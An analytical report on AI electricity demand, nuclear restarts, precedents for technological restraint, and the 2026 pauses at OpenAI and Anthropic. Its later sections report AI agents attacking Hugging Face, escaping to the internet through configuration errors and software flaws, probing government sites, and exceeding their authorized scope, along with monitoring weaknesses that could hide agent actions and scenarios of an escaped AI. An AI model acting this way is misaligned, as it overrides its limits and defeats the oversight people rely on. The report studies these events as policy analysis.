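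They have not shown that low doses are harmless. In 2021 the NRC rejected petitions to abandon the proportional model for lack of convincing evidence. In 2023 a *BMJ* study of about 310,000 nuclear workers by Richardson and colleagues found that cancer deaths rose with dose even at low levels. A regulator could still decide that some precautions cost more than they are worth, but it should say that this is a value judgment.

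The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argues in *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) that governments and companies are using AI's supposed need for power, and a race with China, to justify lower safety thresholds and a weaker regulator. The orders name AI among their reasons, which supports part of this argument. But the nuclear industry wanted most of the reforms long before it could point to data centers, so the argument explains their origin less well. It also applies much less to the restarts. Palisades went through two years of review under the existing rules, and the NRC kept asking about the plant's steam generators until it was satisfied.

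Uncertain demand is another reason to worry about haste. Forecasts of data-center electricity demand for 2028 differ by a factor of nearly two, while a reactor built to a lower standard may run for 60 years. If the demand proves temporary, people living near the plant will bear the additional risk long after that demand has gone.

### What happened to the objections

Inspections and repairs at Palisades have resolved some of the doubts about old equipment. Inspectors found the cracked tubes, Holtec repaired them, and the NRC examined the method. It is still unclear whether an inexperienced operator can run the plant safely, and the tipped assembly and the frightened employees both give reason to doubt it. The repairs also do not address a broader objection from Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, quoted by KSL. He says that old plants were designed for the weather of their time,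 that climate change is making extremes worse, and that the owners are not spending enough on protection.

The government has let demand for electricity outweigh the objection to nuclear waste without resolving that objection. Danly says that spent fuel retains 98 percent of its energy and that the country should treat it as an asset. But the United States has no commercial plant to reprocess it, and reprocessing would still leave waste to bury. The objection to subsidies also remains. Jack Spencer of the Heritage Foundation, which usually supports nuclear power, told KSL he could think of no worse use of taxpayers' money, because demand is strong enough for private investors to pay for the restarts.

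The Energy Department's removal of ALARA fits none of the three categories well. Officials did not answer the objection, because no new evidence preceded the removal, and they did not suspend the rule for a fixed emergency, because the removal has no end date. Outweighing is the closest fit, since they decided that speed now mattered more, but the people who would receive the extra radiation had no chance to comment on that judgment.

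### What the restarts add

American reactors have a total capacity of about 97 GW. The three restarts would add 2.3 percent, and the Google and Amazon uprates another 1.1 percent. Running 92 percent of the time, the restarted plants would produce about 18 terawatt-hours a year. The IEA's forecast implies that data centers will need 240 terawatt-hours more in 2030 than in 2024, so the restarts would cover about 8 percent of that increase. They would cover 1.4 percent of the 166 GW of extra peak demand that utilities expect from all causes.

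This kind of revival can't grow much further. The restarts would reverse three of the 13 closures from 2013 to 2022, and owners have dismantled most of the other ten reactors too far to restart them. To reach 400 GW of nuclear capacity by 2050, companies would have to open more than 12 GW of new reactors every year, and they have not opened any since Vogtle 4 in 2024.

### If AI demand weakens

AI could need less electricity than expected because companies earn too little from the models, because chips and software become more efficient, or because companies or governments deliberately slow AI down. If a slowdown limited only the training of new models, people would keep using the existing ones, which also takes a great deal of electricity. But companies order power years ahead for the growth they expect, so even a partial slowdown could make them cancel or postpone future contracts.

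An AI slowdown would threaten some of these projects far more than others. Palisades has buyers who need electricity for homes and farms. Crane has a 20-year contract, and most of its budget will soon be spent, so finishing it would probably make sense even at a lower electricity price. Duane Arnold has the same contractual protection, but its owner has two years of work left and would save more by stopping than Crane's owner would.

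New large reactors are in roughly the same position as the American plants ordered in 1974. A utility that commits to one now is betting on demand in the late 2030s, and if growth slows before construction is far along, canceling will again be the cheapest course. The ten reactors behind the Energy Department's conditional loans would be the easiest to cancel, because nobody has started building them.

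## AI slowdowns so far and the precedents cited for them

In 2026, AI companies slowed parts of their own work for periods of 11 days to about four months. Years earlier, some researchers had argued that people could hold AI back for much longer, because they had held back other tempting technologies. One of their main precedents was nuclear power, which several countries have since reconsidered.

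### Technologies that people gave up

*Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas, lists technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built. Maas was responding to the common assumption that commercial and military competition will push any powerful technology forward, whatever its risks.

Some of the delays were accidental, as when English sawmills went without machinery for centuries because investors wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed it. In other cases, people decided not to proceed. The United States gave up nuclear-powered cruise missiles, Edward Teller's plans for a 10-gigaton bomb were never carried out, and governments abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs they had begun or considered.

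Only the decisions are relevant to a deliberate slowdown, and many of those were made because of cost, infighting or doubt that the technology would work. Maas found a few cases in which the people in charge seem to have acted because of risk, treaties or public pressure. He suspects that his list is too short, because unbuilt technologies leave few records, and he is probably right. But even a longer list would not show how often restraint works, since he did not count failed attempts. The most complete count is for nuclear weapons, which are an awkward precedent because most governments that considered them gave up, but about ten countries have them.

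The technologies that countries gave up on their own tended to need long work with no profitable use along the way, to belong to a single institution, or to repel the public. Maas thought these features were weak or absent in AI, and he did not claim that AI would be easy to hold back. He also left open whether restraint would be desirable.

### Heninger's estimate of what countries gave up

Jeffrey Heninger studied three cases more closely for AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*: nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet), and challenge trials, which infect vaccinated volunteers on purpose. The project's researchers look for cases where someone could have gained a lot from a technology but held back because of harms to others. They find candidates by brainstorming and asking around, so these cases don't give a success rate either.

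In his March 2023 nuclear study for AI Impacts, Heninger tried to estimate the cost of restraint. He cites figures showing that closing half of Germany's reactors cost $1.6 billion a year in operating costs and $1.8 billion in climate damage, and that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. The closures avoided waste and accident risks valued at about $0.2 billion a year.

His estimate for the United States is weaker. He assumes that under different rules nuclear power could cost $20 per megawatt-hour less than coal. Replacing coal with nuclear for a fifth of the country's electricity would then save $16 billion a year. But he acknowledges that replacing natural gas would save almost nothing, and gas has already taken over much of coal's share. He also blames regulation for a stall that began mainly because demand slowed, so some of the savings he counts were probably never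 available.

Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, thinks the biggest doubt about all three cases is who could have captured the value. Everybody breathes cleaner air when a reactor replaces a coal plant, so no single company was tempted by the whole benefit. He expects companies to capture more of AI's value, which would make AI harder to resist than nuclear power was.

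### The nuclear precedent since 2023

Heninger named 11 countries that had rejected nuclear power or were leaving it. The table omits two of them, Georgia and Uruguay, which get most of their electricity from hydropower or wind and had less reason to reconsider when gas became scarce.

| Since March 2023 | Countries | Number out of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the law in favor of nuclear power | Belgium, Italy, Taiwan | 3 |
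| Proposed a change or began to study one | Denmark, Ireland, Switzerland | 3 |
| Kept their policy | Austria, Germany, Spain | 3 |
| Began to build a reactor | None | 0 |

Six of the nine have therefore moved toward nuclear power, at least in policy, in less than four years. Japan, which Heninger treated separately, has also restarted more reactors. But Germany and Taiwan closed their last reactors in the same period.

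Heninger was right that political decisions can keep a valuable technology out of a country for decades. Italy shut its last reactor by 1990 and still has none. But the restraint on nuclear power was less secure than it looked in early 2023. The gas shortage was only one of the pressures on it, and elections were another.

The zero in the last row is poor evidence that restraint held, because a country can lift its ban on reactors and show no visible change for ten years. AI training can resume almost as soon as a company lifts its limit.

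The restraint on challenge trials is better evidence for Heninger's side, because it survived a severe shock. Korzekwa estimates that such trials might have brought COVID vaccines more than a month sooner and saved many thousands of lives. Yet nobody ran one for a COVID vaccine until regulators had approved several vaccines using evidence from ordinary trials. Medical ethics boards enforced the norm, and drug companies would have risked their reputations by defying it. The norm was also easier to keep because ordinary trials were collecting cases quickly, which offered another way to get a vaccine.

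In AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, Heninger applies these precedents to AI and thinks ordinary regulation could plausibly stop progress for about 50 years without a global police state. He concedes that people can do AI research remotely, copy a finished system as software, and profit greatly from it. But training the leading models takes a great deal of computing hardware, and only a few companies can make its most advanced parts, so regulators could control the hardware. The 50-year figure fits American reactors better than the world's, since China kept building them.

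### What OpenAI and Anthropic limited in 2026

The slowdowns so far are far shorter, and each company chose its own.

| Company | What it limited | How long | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Release of its Mythos model | February to June | Ended |
| OpenAI | Some frontier training | About two weeks in summer, longer for its largest run | Resumed |
| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days from September 20 | Resumed October 1 |
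| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | No end date given | Unclear |
| Anthropic | Initial training of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | In force |

OpenAI's summer pause followed an attack by its own AI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also moving resources toward safety. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), its largest planned training run stayed on hold until August 28.

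In September, OpenAI paused training again after a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that this was the second pause in three months. The company resumed on October 1, "11 days" after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. But Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene* dates the decision to a Friday, evidently September 25, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites. OpenAI may have stopped one run first and the rest later, in which case the full pause lasted less than a week.

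During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted systems. Some escaped to the live internet through previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws it found and blocked internet access before resuming training. In a separate review, two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, had found other weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

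Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. On December 2 the company agreed to offer its Astra models to more developers and businesses, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*. The announcement mentions "Astra and Sol 6.2 models", so it is unclear whether OpenAI has released a newer Astra.

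### Anthropic's six weeks

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for a slower pace in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of AI, and that the United States coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would add speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves. Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

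He also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers a thief would need to copy it) and to improve its alignment (how well its behavior matches what people intend). No incident had prompted the delay, according to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Smaller research runs continue, and more than 100 employees are moving to safety and security work, joining dozens who have already moved, according to *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026).

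Critics doubt that the delay slowed Anthropic much. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that no outsider saw the original schedule or can check the new one, and that Anthropic released two new models on November 9. The company had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" to investors in October, before its stock market listing. Anthropic probably did not invent the delay, because false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, but the disclosure does not show how much the delay slowed the company.

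A rough calculation suggests the delay has a modest effect. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Even if all progress stopped for six weeks, the other 46 weeks of the year at double speed would bring as much progress as 92 weeks at the old speed.

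### An accord without a speed limit

On September 29, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check those controls, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee the results. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or single testing method.

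These terms don't limit how fast anyone develops AI, so the accord is not a deliberate slowdown. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums them up as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord may still make a later limit easier to enforce if the auditors get real access, which is doubtful so far. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that Anthropic and OpenAI have given evaluators some access but not the full employee-like access the companies promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

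### What would end each limit

The written conditions for ending a slowdown include both someone showing that the next step is safe and a rival catching up. Showing that the step is safe answers the objection to taking it. A rival catching up doesn't answer that objection, but it means there is more to lose by waiting.

| Document or decision | Condition for going ahead | Type of condition | Who judges |
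|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence Statement, October 2025 | Broad scientific consensus on safety, and strong public support | Evidence and consent | Not specified |
| OpenAI's September pause | Confidence in additional safeguards | Evidence | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | Satisfactory progress on security and alignment | Evidence | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Outside pressure | OpenAI |
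| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, February 2026 | Anthropic lacks a significant lead over a competitor | Outside pressure | Anthropic |

The Future of Life Institute's Superintelligence Statement is the strictest. It calls for a ban on developing AI that far exceeds human abilities until there is both a scientific consensus that it is safe and strong public support. An urgent need might win over the public, but it could not produce a scientific consensus on safety. The statement is a petition, however, and is not binding.

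The two company pauses also depend on evidence, but the company gathering it profits from resuming. Korzekwa thinks restraint worked in his cases partly because regulators had the opposite incentive. People blame regulators for approving something harmful but rarely for refusing something useful. The law Amodei proposes would move toward relying on regulators by letting the government block models whose safety has not kept up with their abilities.

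The argument for OpenAI's provision on rivals is reasonable, since withholding a dangerous ability protects fewer people if it is already available elsewhere. Before relaxing its requirements, OpenAI has to confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. But a careless rival does not make OpenAI's model safer, and two companies that follow this reasoning can each lower their standards in response to the other.

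Anthropic used to promise in its policy to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the February version, the company would not pause without a significant lead, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). According to Amodei, American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so that exception could apply most of the time. Anthropic delayed its next model anyway, which suggests it will sometimes do more than its policy requires, at least when the delay is shorter than the usual gap between companies.

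## Needs that could end a deliberate slowdown of frontier AI

OpenAI and Anthropic have said they will lift their limits when they are satisfied with their safeguards. An emergency could end a slowdown sooner, while the objections to going faster still stood, much as the 2022 gas crisis saved two Belgian reactors. The argument that this will happen has four premises:

1. A severe need arises while the slowdown is in force.
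2. Decision-makers believe that more capable AI would help meet it.
3. The more capable AI could arrive in time.
4. The people who control the slowdown give way.

The argument predicts what people would do, which may differ from what they should do. Its second premise requires only that people believe more capable AI would help, and they could be wrong, as people were about hydroxychloroquine for COVID. Ending a slowdown would be justified only if more capable AI actually helped, and by enough to outweigh the added risk.

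### Where the argument can fail

The AI slowdowns of 2026 lasted a few months at most, so a typical slowdown would probably end before any emergency arose. A severe need is close to certain to arise only if a slowdown lasts many years.

The case for more capable AI is weak wherever something other than intelligence is in short supply. Amodei made this point in a 2024 essay, writing that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust", a line that TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* revisits. For example, a smarter model cannot make cases accumulate faster in a vaccine trial. Even where intelligence is scarce, the models companies already have may supply enough.

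How soon a new model could help in an emergency depends on what the slowdown limits. A company that has trained a model but held back its release could give it to a hospital or an army within days. If the company has stopped training, the next model needs months of training and testing, and the emergency may be over by then. An emergency is a much better argument for sharing an existing model than for training a new one.

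People under pressure can also make only partial concessions. Germany kept its last reactors running for only 15 extra weeks, and no COVID challenge trial began until regulators had authorized vaccines based on ordinary trials. AI companies may be easier to persuade to speed up again, because they profit from going faster. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slower pace, and he asks whether the industry should police itself at all.

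### Who could grant an exception

For now, each company can lift its own limits. The US government's role is less clear. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Licensing System* that the administration has not published its framework, so outsiders do not know which models it covers. Under the law Amodei proposes, the regulator would presumably rule on exceptions.

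Neither company has set out an exception for emergencies. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and lists cyber defense and new treatments among the benefits. It also proposes limits on how far AI may surpass people, to be loosened as safety techniques and human abilities improve. OpenAI adds that it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control to get it, which, taken literally, means that no emergency could justify giving up that control.

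Some advocates of a pause have ruled out exceptions. The American AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* in 2023 that there could be no exceptions, "including for governments or militaries". He said he might allow one for AI trained only on biology, without text from the internet, but would drop even that if it complicated the ban. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down is not enough. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he dismisses Anthropic's latest limit as hopelessly small. thezvi wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant developer, because the answer would show how much of Amodei's opposition to a pause depends on China.

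### Defense against AI-assisted cyberattack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, reported in December 2025 that leading models completed apprentice-level hacking tasks about half the time, up from about a tenth in early 2024. In April 2026 it found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders watching it.

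In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misbehaving AI agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. AISI's tests do not establish a danger this severe. In his November essay, Amodei also expects well-built AI to be among the best defenses against AI that others build carelessly or misuse.

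Newer models are better at some of this work. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) describes a test in which models tried to turn 50 known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Mythos Preview succeeded in 181 of 250 attempts, and the earlier Opus 4.6 succeeded in two. But Anthropic designed and ran the test, removed some of the browser's defenses, and started each attempt from a crash that somebody had already found.

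Anthropic gave defenders a head start through Project Glasswing, which let organizations that secure critical software use Mythos from April. By July, these partners had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. The count comes from a survey of a limited number of them, and Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times as high.

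Repairs have been much slower where Anthropic reported flaws in other people's software. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 findings reported by Anthropic, of which 217 (0.6 percent) were marked as fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic has attributed the gap between findings and fixes to a shortage of people to check the work.

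These figures don't show how many flaws the Glasswing partners fixed in their own products. An organization that controls its code and has enough staff can move faster. Anthropic dealt with more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its own systems, according to UA.News.

For open-source software, a stronger model would probably lengthen the list of known flaws before shortening it, unless maintainers trusted the model to write and check the repairs too. Paying more maintainers would help sooner. Experts at a Washington panel on December 1 warned that AI could make attacks on critical infrastructure faster and harder to stop, and urged closer cooperation between AI developers and infrastructure operators, according to Keith (2026), in *AI Cybersecurity Risks Put Pressure on Next Congress to Establish Safeguards*.

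Whether defenders need a new model also depends on who has slowed down. If every leading developer has, attackers cannot get a stronger model either, except by stealing one. Defenders would therefore probably need a new model mainly when somebody outside the slowdown already had one.

### A pandemic or an engineered pathogen

The COVID vaccines are a good test of how much time better AI could save. Moderna designed its vaccine in three days, but the first American authorization took 336 days, and trials and manufacturing took up most of the rest of that time. An AI that designed a vaccine instantly would therefore have saved very little time.

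AI played a small part in developing the Covid-19 vaccines in 2020. Moderna used software to help choose mRNA sequences, and Pfizer used a machine-learning tool to check its trial data. Pfizer says the data were ready 22 hours after the trial had enough cases.

AI has contributed more to drug design since then. Insilico Medicine used it to select a target for rentosertib, a treatment for a fatal lung disease, and to design the molecule. In a 2025 trial with 71 patients, those on the highest dose gained an average of 98 milliliters of lung capacity in 12 weeks, while those on placebo lost 20. The result is encouraging, but each group had fewer than 20 people. The AI was also specialized software, which a limit on the most capable general-purpose models might not affect.

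More capable AI could still help by picking better candidates. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that each vaccine candidate has a 30 percent chance of success, so that six give an 88 percent chance that at least one works. If AI doubled each candidate's chance to 60 percent, two candidates would give

1 − 0.4² = 84 percent,

almost as good as the original six. Governments could save money this way, but in 2020 they showed that they could get much the same protection by paying for more candidates. The gain would be larger for a disease such as HIV, for which nobody has found a vaccine design that works.

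If a pathogen were engineered, AI might have helped create it. In October 2025, Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign toxins so that the software DNA manufacturers use to screen orders missed many of them. The researchers and the manufacturers then updated the software without needing a new frontier model, and it caught about 97 percent of the redesigned toxins most likely to work.

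In a pandemic, masks, tests, ventilation and idle vaccine factories would all help sooner than a newly trained model. Health officials can relax their own rules for a vaccine, but they couldn't relax a limit on AI training. They would have to ask the company, or whichever agency enforced the limit, to relax it.

### Recession, public debt and an aging workforce

The economic case for ending a slowdown is that AI could let fewer workers produce more, which would raise tax revenue and help pay for pensions, though the forecast gains are modest. In September 2025 the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, estimated that AI would raise American output by 1.5 percent by 2035 and cut federal deficits by $400 billion over ten years. That deficit reduction is less than 2 percent of the roughly $22 trillion in deficits that the Congressional Budget Office projected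 for those years.

AI's measured effect on productivity varies greatly with the task. One study of customer support agents found that an AI assistant raised the number of problems they solved per hour by about 15 percent. METR found in 2025 that experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with the AI tools of the time, although they believed they had been faster. Its follow-up in early 2026 suggested a speedup but could not measure it well, partly because many programmers refused to work without AI. In a survey of almost 6,000 executives in four countries, published in February 2026, more than 80 percent reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity over the previous three years.

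These results may understate what the latest models can do, but they suggest that most firms have yet to make full use of older ones. If a slowdown limited only new models, those firms would still have plenty of existing AI to adopt. Alternatives such as later retirement, immigration and higher taxes need no new technology, though voters dislike all three.

A recession could also create pressure to end a slowdown. The economist Jason Furman calculated that without investment in software and information-processing equipment, the American economy would have grown at an annual rate of only 0.1 percent in the first half of 2025. If a slowdown stopped companies from building data centers, it could contribute to a recession, and politicians might then end the slowdown more to restore the construction spending than to get more capable AI. No source shows that this would happen, and a slowdown that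 limited training but not the use of existing models would face less of this pressure.

### War or a rival's advance

A rival's lead in AI is the only need on this list that more capable AI would address almost by definition. American officials already treat it as urgent. After the hacks by AI agents in 2026, President Trump and his administration argued for fewer regulations, citing the danger of Chinese dominance, according to CyberScoop's *Citing China, President Trump doubles down on hands-off approach to AI regulation* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both have policies that allow them to relax their precautions when a rival moves ahead or draws close.

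An AI laboratory's report, as summarized by Fudan University, argues that a company that paused alone would fall behind without making the world much safer. It proposes a joint pause by leading laboratories in several countries, with a way to verify that they comply.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* tests the assumption that China would overtake the United States if American AI development slowed. Chinese laboratories learn from the outputs of American models, copy methods that American companies have already shown to work, and get some ideas through gossip and spying. ChinaTalk calls this drafting, after the way a cyclist saves energy by riding behind another. It estimates that Chinese laboratories are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind without drafting.

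If American companies delayed each release by six months, Chinese laboratories would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the gap might not narrow much. Limits on computing power or automated research would reduce the American lead but probably not eliminate it. This is one analyst's estimate, and it assumes that China could not compensate for the delayed models by investing more in its own research. Theft of model weights would also undo much of the benefit of delaying a release. Even so, the estimate gives good reason to doubt that a slowdown of a few months would put China ahead.

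The fear could end a slowdown even if ChinaTalk is right, because governments cannot see how far their rivals have got. Washington could respond to a suspected lead by tightening export controls on chips, protecting model weights better or negotiating a joint limit. Each would take time and leave doubts about whether it had worked, but an American company could resume training at once.

War is a different sort of need because armies can use existing models from the first day, and a new model that takes months to train may not be ready before a short war ends. But a wartime government has unusual power over companies. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private production, because Anthropic refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic still refused,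 and the Pentagon labeled it a supply-chain risk instead.

The dispute concerned the use of existing models, and it is unclear whether the law could force a company to train a new one. OpenAI's defense contracts also forbid using its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). No major war between powers with advanced AI has yet tested those limits.

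### An energy or food crisis

Europe's gas shortage of 2026 is a recent test of whether an energy crisis could create a need for better AI. Governments turned to stored gas, coal plants and nuclear plans. A better model might eventually help design batteries or reactors, but people would still have to build them, and any help would come too late for the winter that created the need.

An energy crisis could even strengthen a slowdown, because training frontier models uses a lot of electricity and governments would put heating homes first. In 2025 Texas passed a law that lets its grid operator cut power to large new users, such as data centers, during an emergency.

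AI already helps farmers without the newest general-purpose models. In 2025 the Indian government sent about 38 million farmers monsoon forecasts based on AI weather models, some of them weeks before the rain arrived. Such models are small enough to run on modest hardware. In a famine, grain reserves, fertilizer and open trade would help much sooner than a crop designed with AI's help, which would still need several seasons of trials.

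### AI that has escaped control, and research on safety

Some researchers hope to use advanced AI to work out how to control still more advanced AI. If human researchers could not keep up, a slowdown might delay the tools they needed. An escaped AI copying itself across the internet would make the need for those tools more urgent.

Current models seem to give safety researchers plenty to study. In his September essay, Amodei calls them "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong, and argues that another year or two before AI reaches critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that agents running one of its existing models had outperformed its own researchers on a narrow problem in supervising AI. The agents' best method did not clearly help when the company tried it on a production model, so the result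 is only a hint of what automated safety research could do.

Using stronger AI to make AI safe is circular, because people would have to trust the stronger system before they had worked out how to make AI safe. OpenAI acknowledges that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. A new model could therefore add to the safety work that researchers wanted it to do.

If an AI escaped during a slowdown that covered all the leading developers, it would probably be no more capable than the models still under their control. The defenders could run many copies of those models, using far more computing power than the escaped AI would probably be able to steal. They could also cut off the machines it was using. This reasoning fails if the escaped AI can improve itself quickly, or if the controlled copies share its goals and refuse to help.

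Anthropic's newest limit already leaves room for safety work. The company will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to make future models more capable, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). The wording Häggström quotes does not forbid using the model for safety research or cyber defense during the wait. He objects that the wait is too short. Even over six generations of models, the waits would add up to only 12 weeks.

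### Shocks that would tighten a slowdown

A serious AI accident would give people a reason to slow down further. The July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents hurt nobody and did little economic damage, yet it led to a pause at OpenAI. Amodei says the attack and the growing use of AI to build AI convinced him of the need for a slower pace. An accident that killed people would presumably have a stronger effect. That effect could also outlast the alarm, as it did after Three Mile Island, when new rules made half-built reactors more expensive to finish.

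Mass job loss would probably push the same way. In December 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders called for a halt to new data centers, partly because he feared that AI would eliminate jobs faster than society could adapt. But unemployment also lowers tax revenue, so the same job losses might make a government want the growth expected from AI while its voters wanted protection from AI.

In the decision rule, an AI-enabled attack likewise raises both B, the benefit of stronger defenses, and R, the weight of the objections. In the earlier illustration, a shock that raised B to 80 let the project go ahead because C + R was only 70. If an attack also raises R from 30 to 45, C + R reaches 85 and the project stays blocked.

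Responses to the Hugging Face attack split this way. OpenAI paused some training, while the Trump administration continued to argue against regulation. Which response wins may depend on the cause of an attack, because people who blame a careless American company will want tighter limits, while those who blame China will want stronger American models.

A mathematical result from Anthropic could support either side of the debate over a slowdown. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) describes an attack on lattice-based encryption, which is designed to resist quantum computers. The attack poses no practical threat because it would need a quantum computer larger than the Earth, but it surprised independent researchers and followed days of rumors about a much worse result. The work also showed that a fairly simple change could protect closely related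 methods. A critic could cite it as a reason to restrict models capable of such work, and a cryptographer could cite it as a reason to keep using them to look for weaknesses.

Companies can partly satisfy both demands by sharing a model with defenders while withholding it from everyone else. Anthropic did this with Mythos in the spring. According to CNA, its program now has three tiers, and the company and the US government jointly vet the organizations with the fewest restrictions. Selective access does not require training a stronger model, so an attack could lead to wider sharing and slower development at the same time.

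### Ranking the six needs

The ranking below is a judgment of how plausibly each need could end a slowdown, not of how good a reason it would be to end one.

| Rank | Need | Belief that more capable AI would help | Could it arrive in time? | Would those in control give way? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | War or a rival's advance | Very strong | Yes for a long rivalry, doubtful for a short war | Likely, and company policies already allow for it |
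| 2 | Defense against cyberattack | Strong, with some test results behind it | Quickly if the model exists | Likely for selected defenders |
| 3 | Escaped AI or safety research | Strong among some developers | Possibly | Divided, because the remedy resembles the danger |
| 4 | Pandemic or engineered pathogen | Plausible | Too late for most of a first wave | Likely for a narrow medical use |
| 5 | Recession, debt or aging | Common, but measured gains are uneven | Over years | Gradually, under political pressure |
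| 6 | Energy or food crisis | Weak | Rarely | Unlikely, since training competes for power |

A rival's advance ranks first because the fear of it can last for years and need not be accurate. It also directly affects the people who control the slowdown, since they would lose money or power by falling behind. ChinaTalk's analysis weakens the case for ending the slowdown, but does less to reduce the temptation to end it.

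Cyber defense ranks second because newer models are measurably better at it and can be put to use the day a company shares them. It would rank first as a reason to share existing models, but it ranks lower as a reason to train new ones because so many of the flaws that Mythos found have yet to be fixed.

The order of the next two needs, safety research and a deadly pandemic, is less certain. A pandemic would create far more public pressure than a shortage of safety researchers. But the AI companies decide what safety research needs, so they could make an exception for it without waiting for an emergency or asking anyone else. A pathogen that defeated every known vaccine design would move the pandemic above safety research.

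Economic needs last long enough for new models to arrive, but they rarely force a decision at a particular moment. They are more likely to weaken a slowdown through repeated small concessions. Energy and food needs rank last because they come from shortages of fuel, fertilizer or grain, and the training run would use up some of the fuel.

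## How fast AI development could resume, and whether exemptions could contain it

A company that halts a training run but keeps its chips, staff and code can start again within days or weeks, whereas building or reopening a reactor takes years. Frontier AI development could therefore restart in response to a shock that ends long before a reactor could be finished.

OpenAI's largest planned training run shows how this can happen. The run used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior scored well. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced on August 18 that the run was on hold. *Path to Astra* (2026), also from OpenAI, reports that the run restarted on August 28. OpenAI did not say when the hold began, but if it began after the July attack on Hugging Face, it lasted less than seven weeks.

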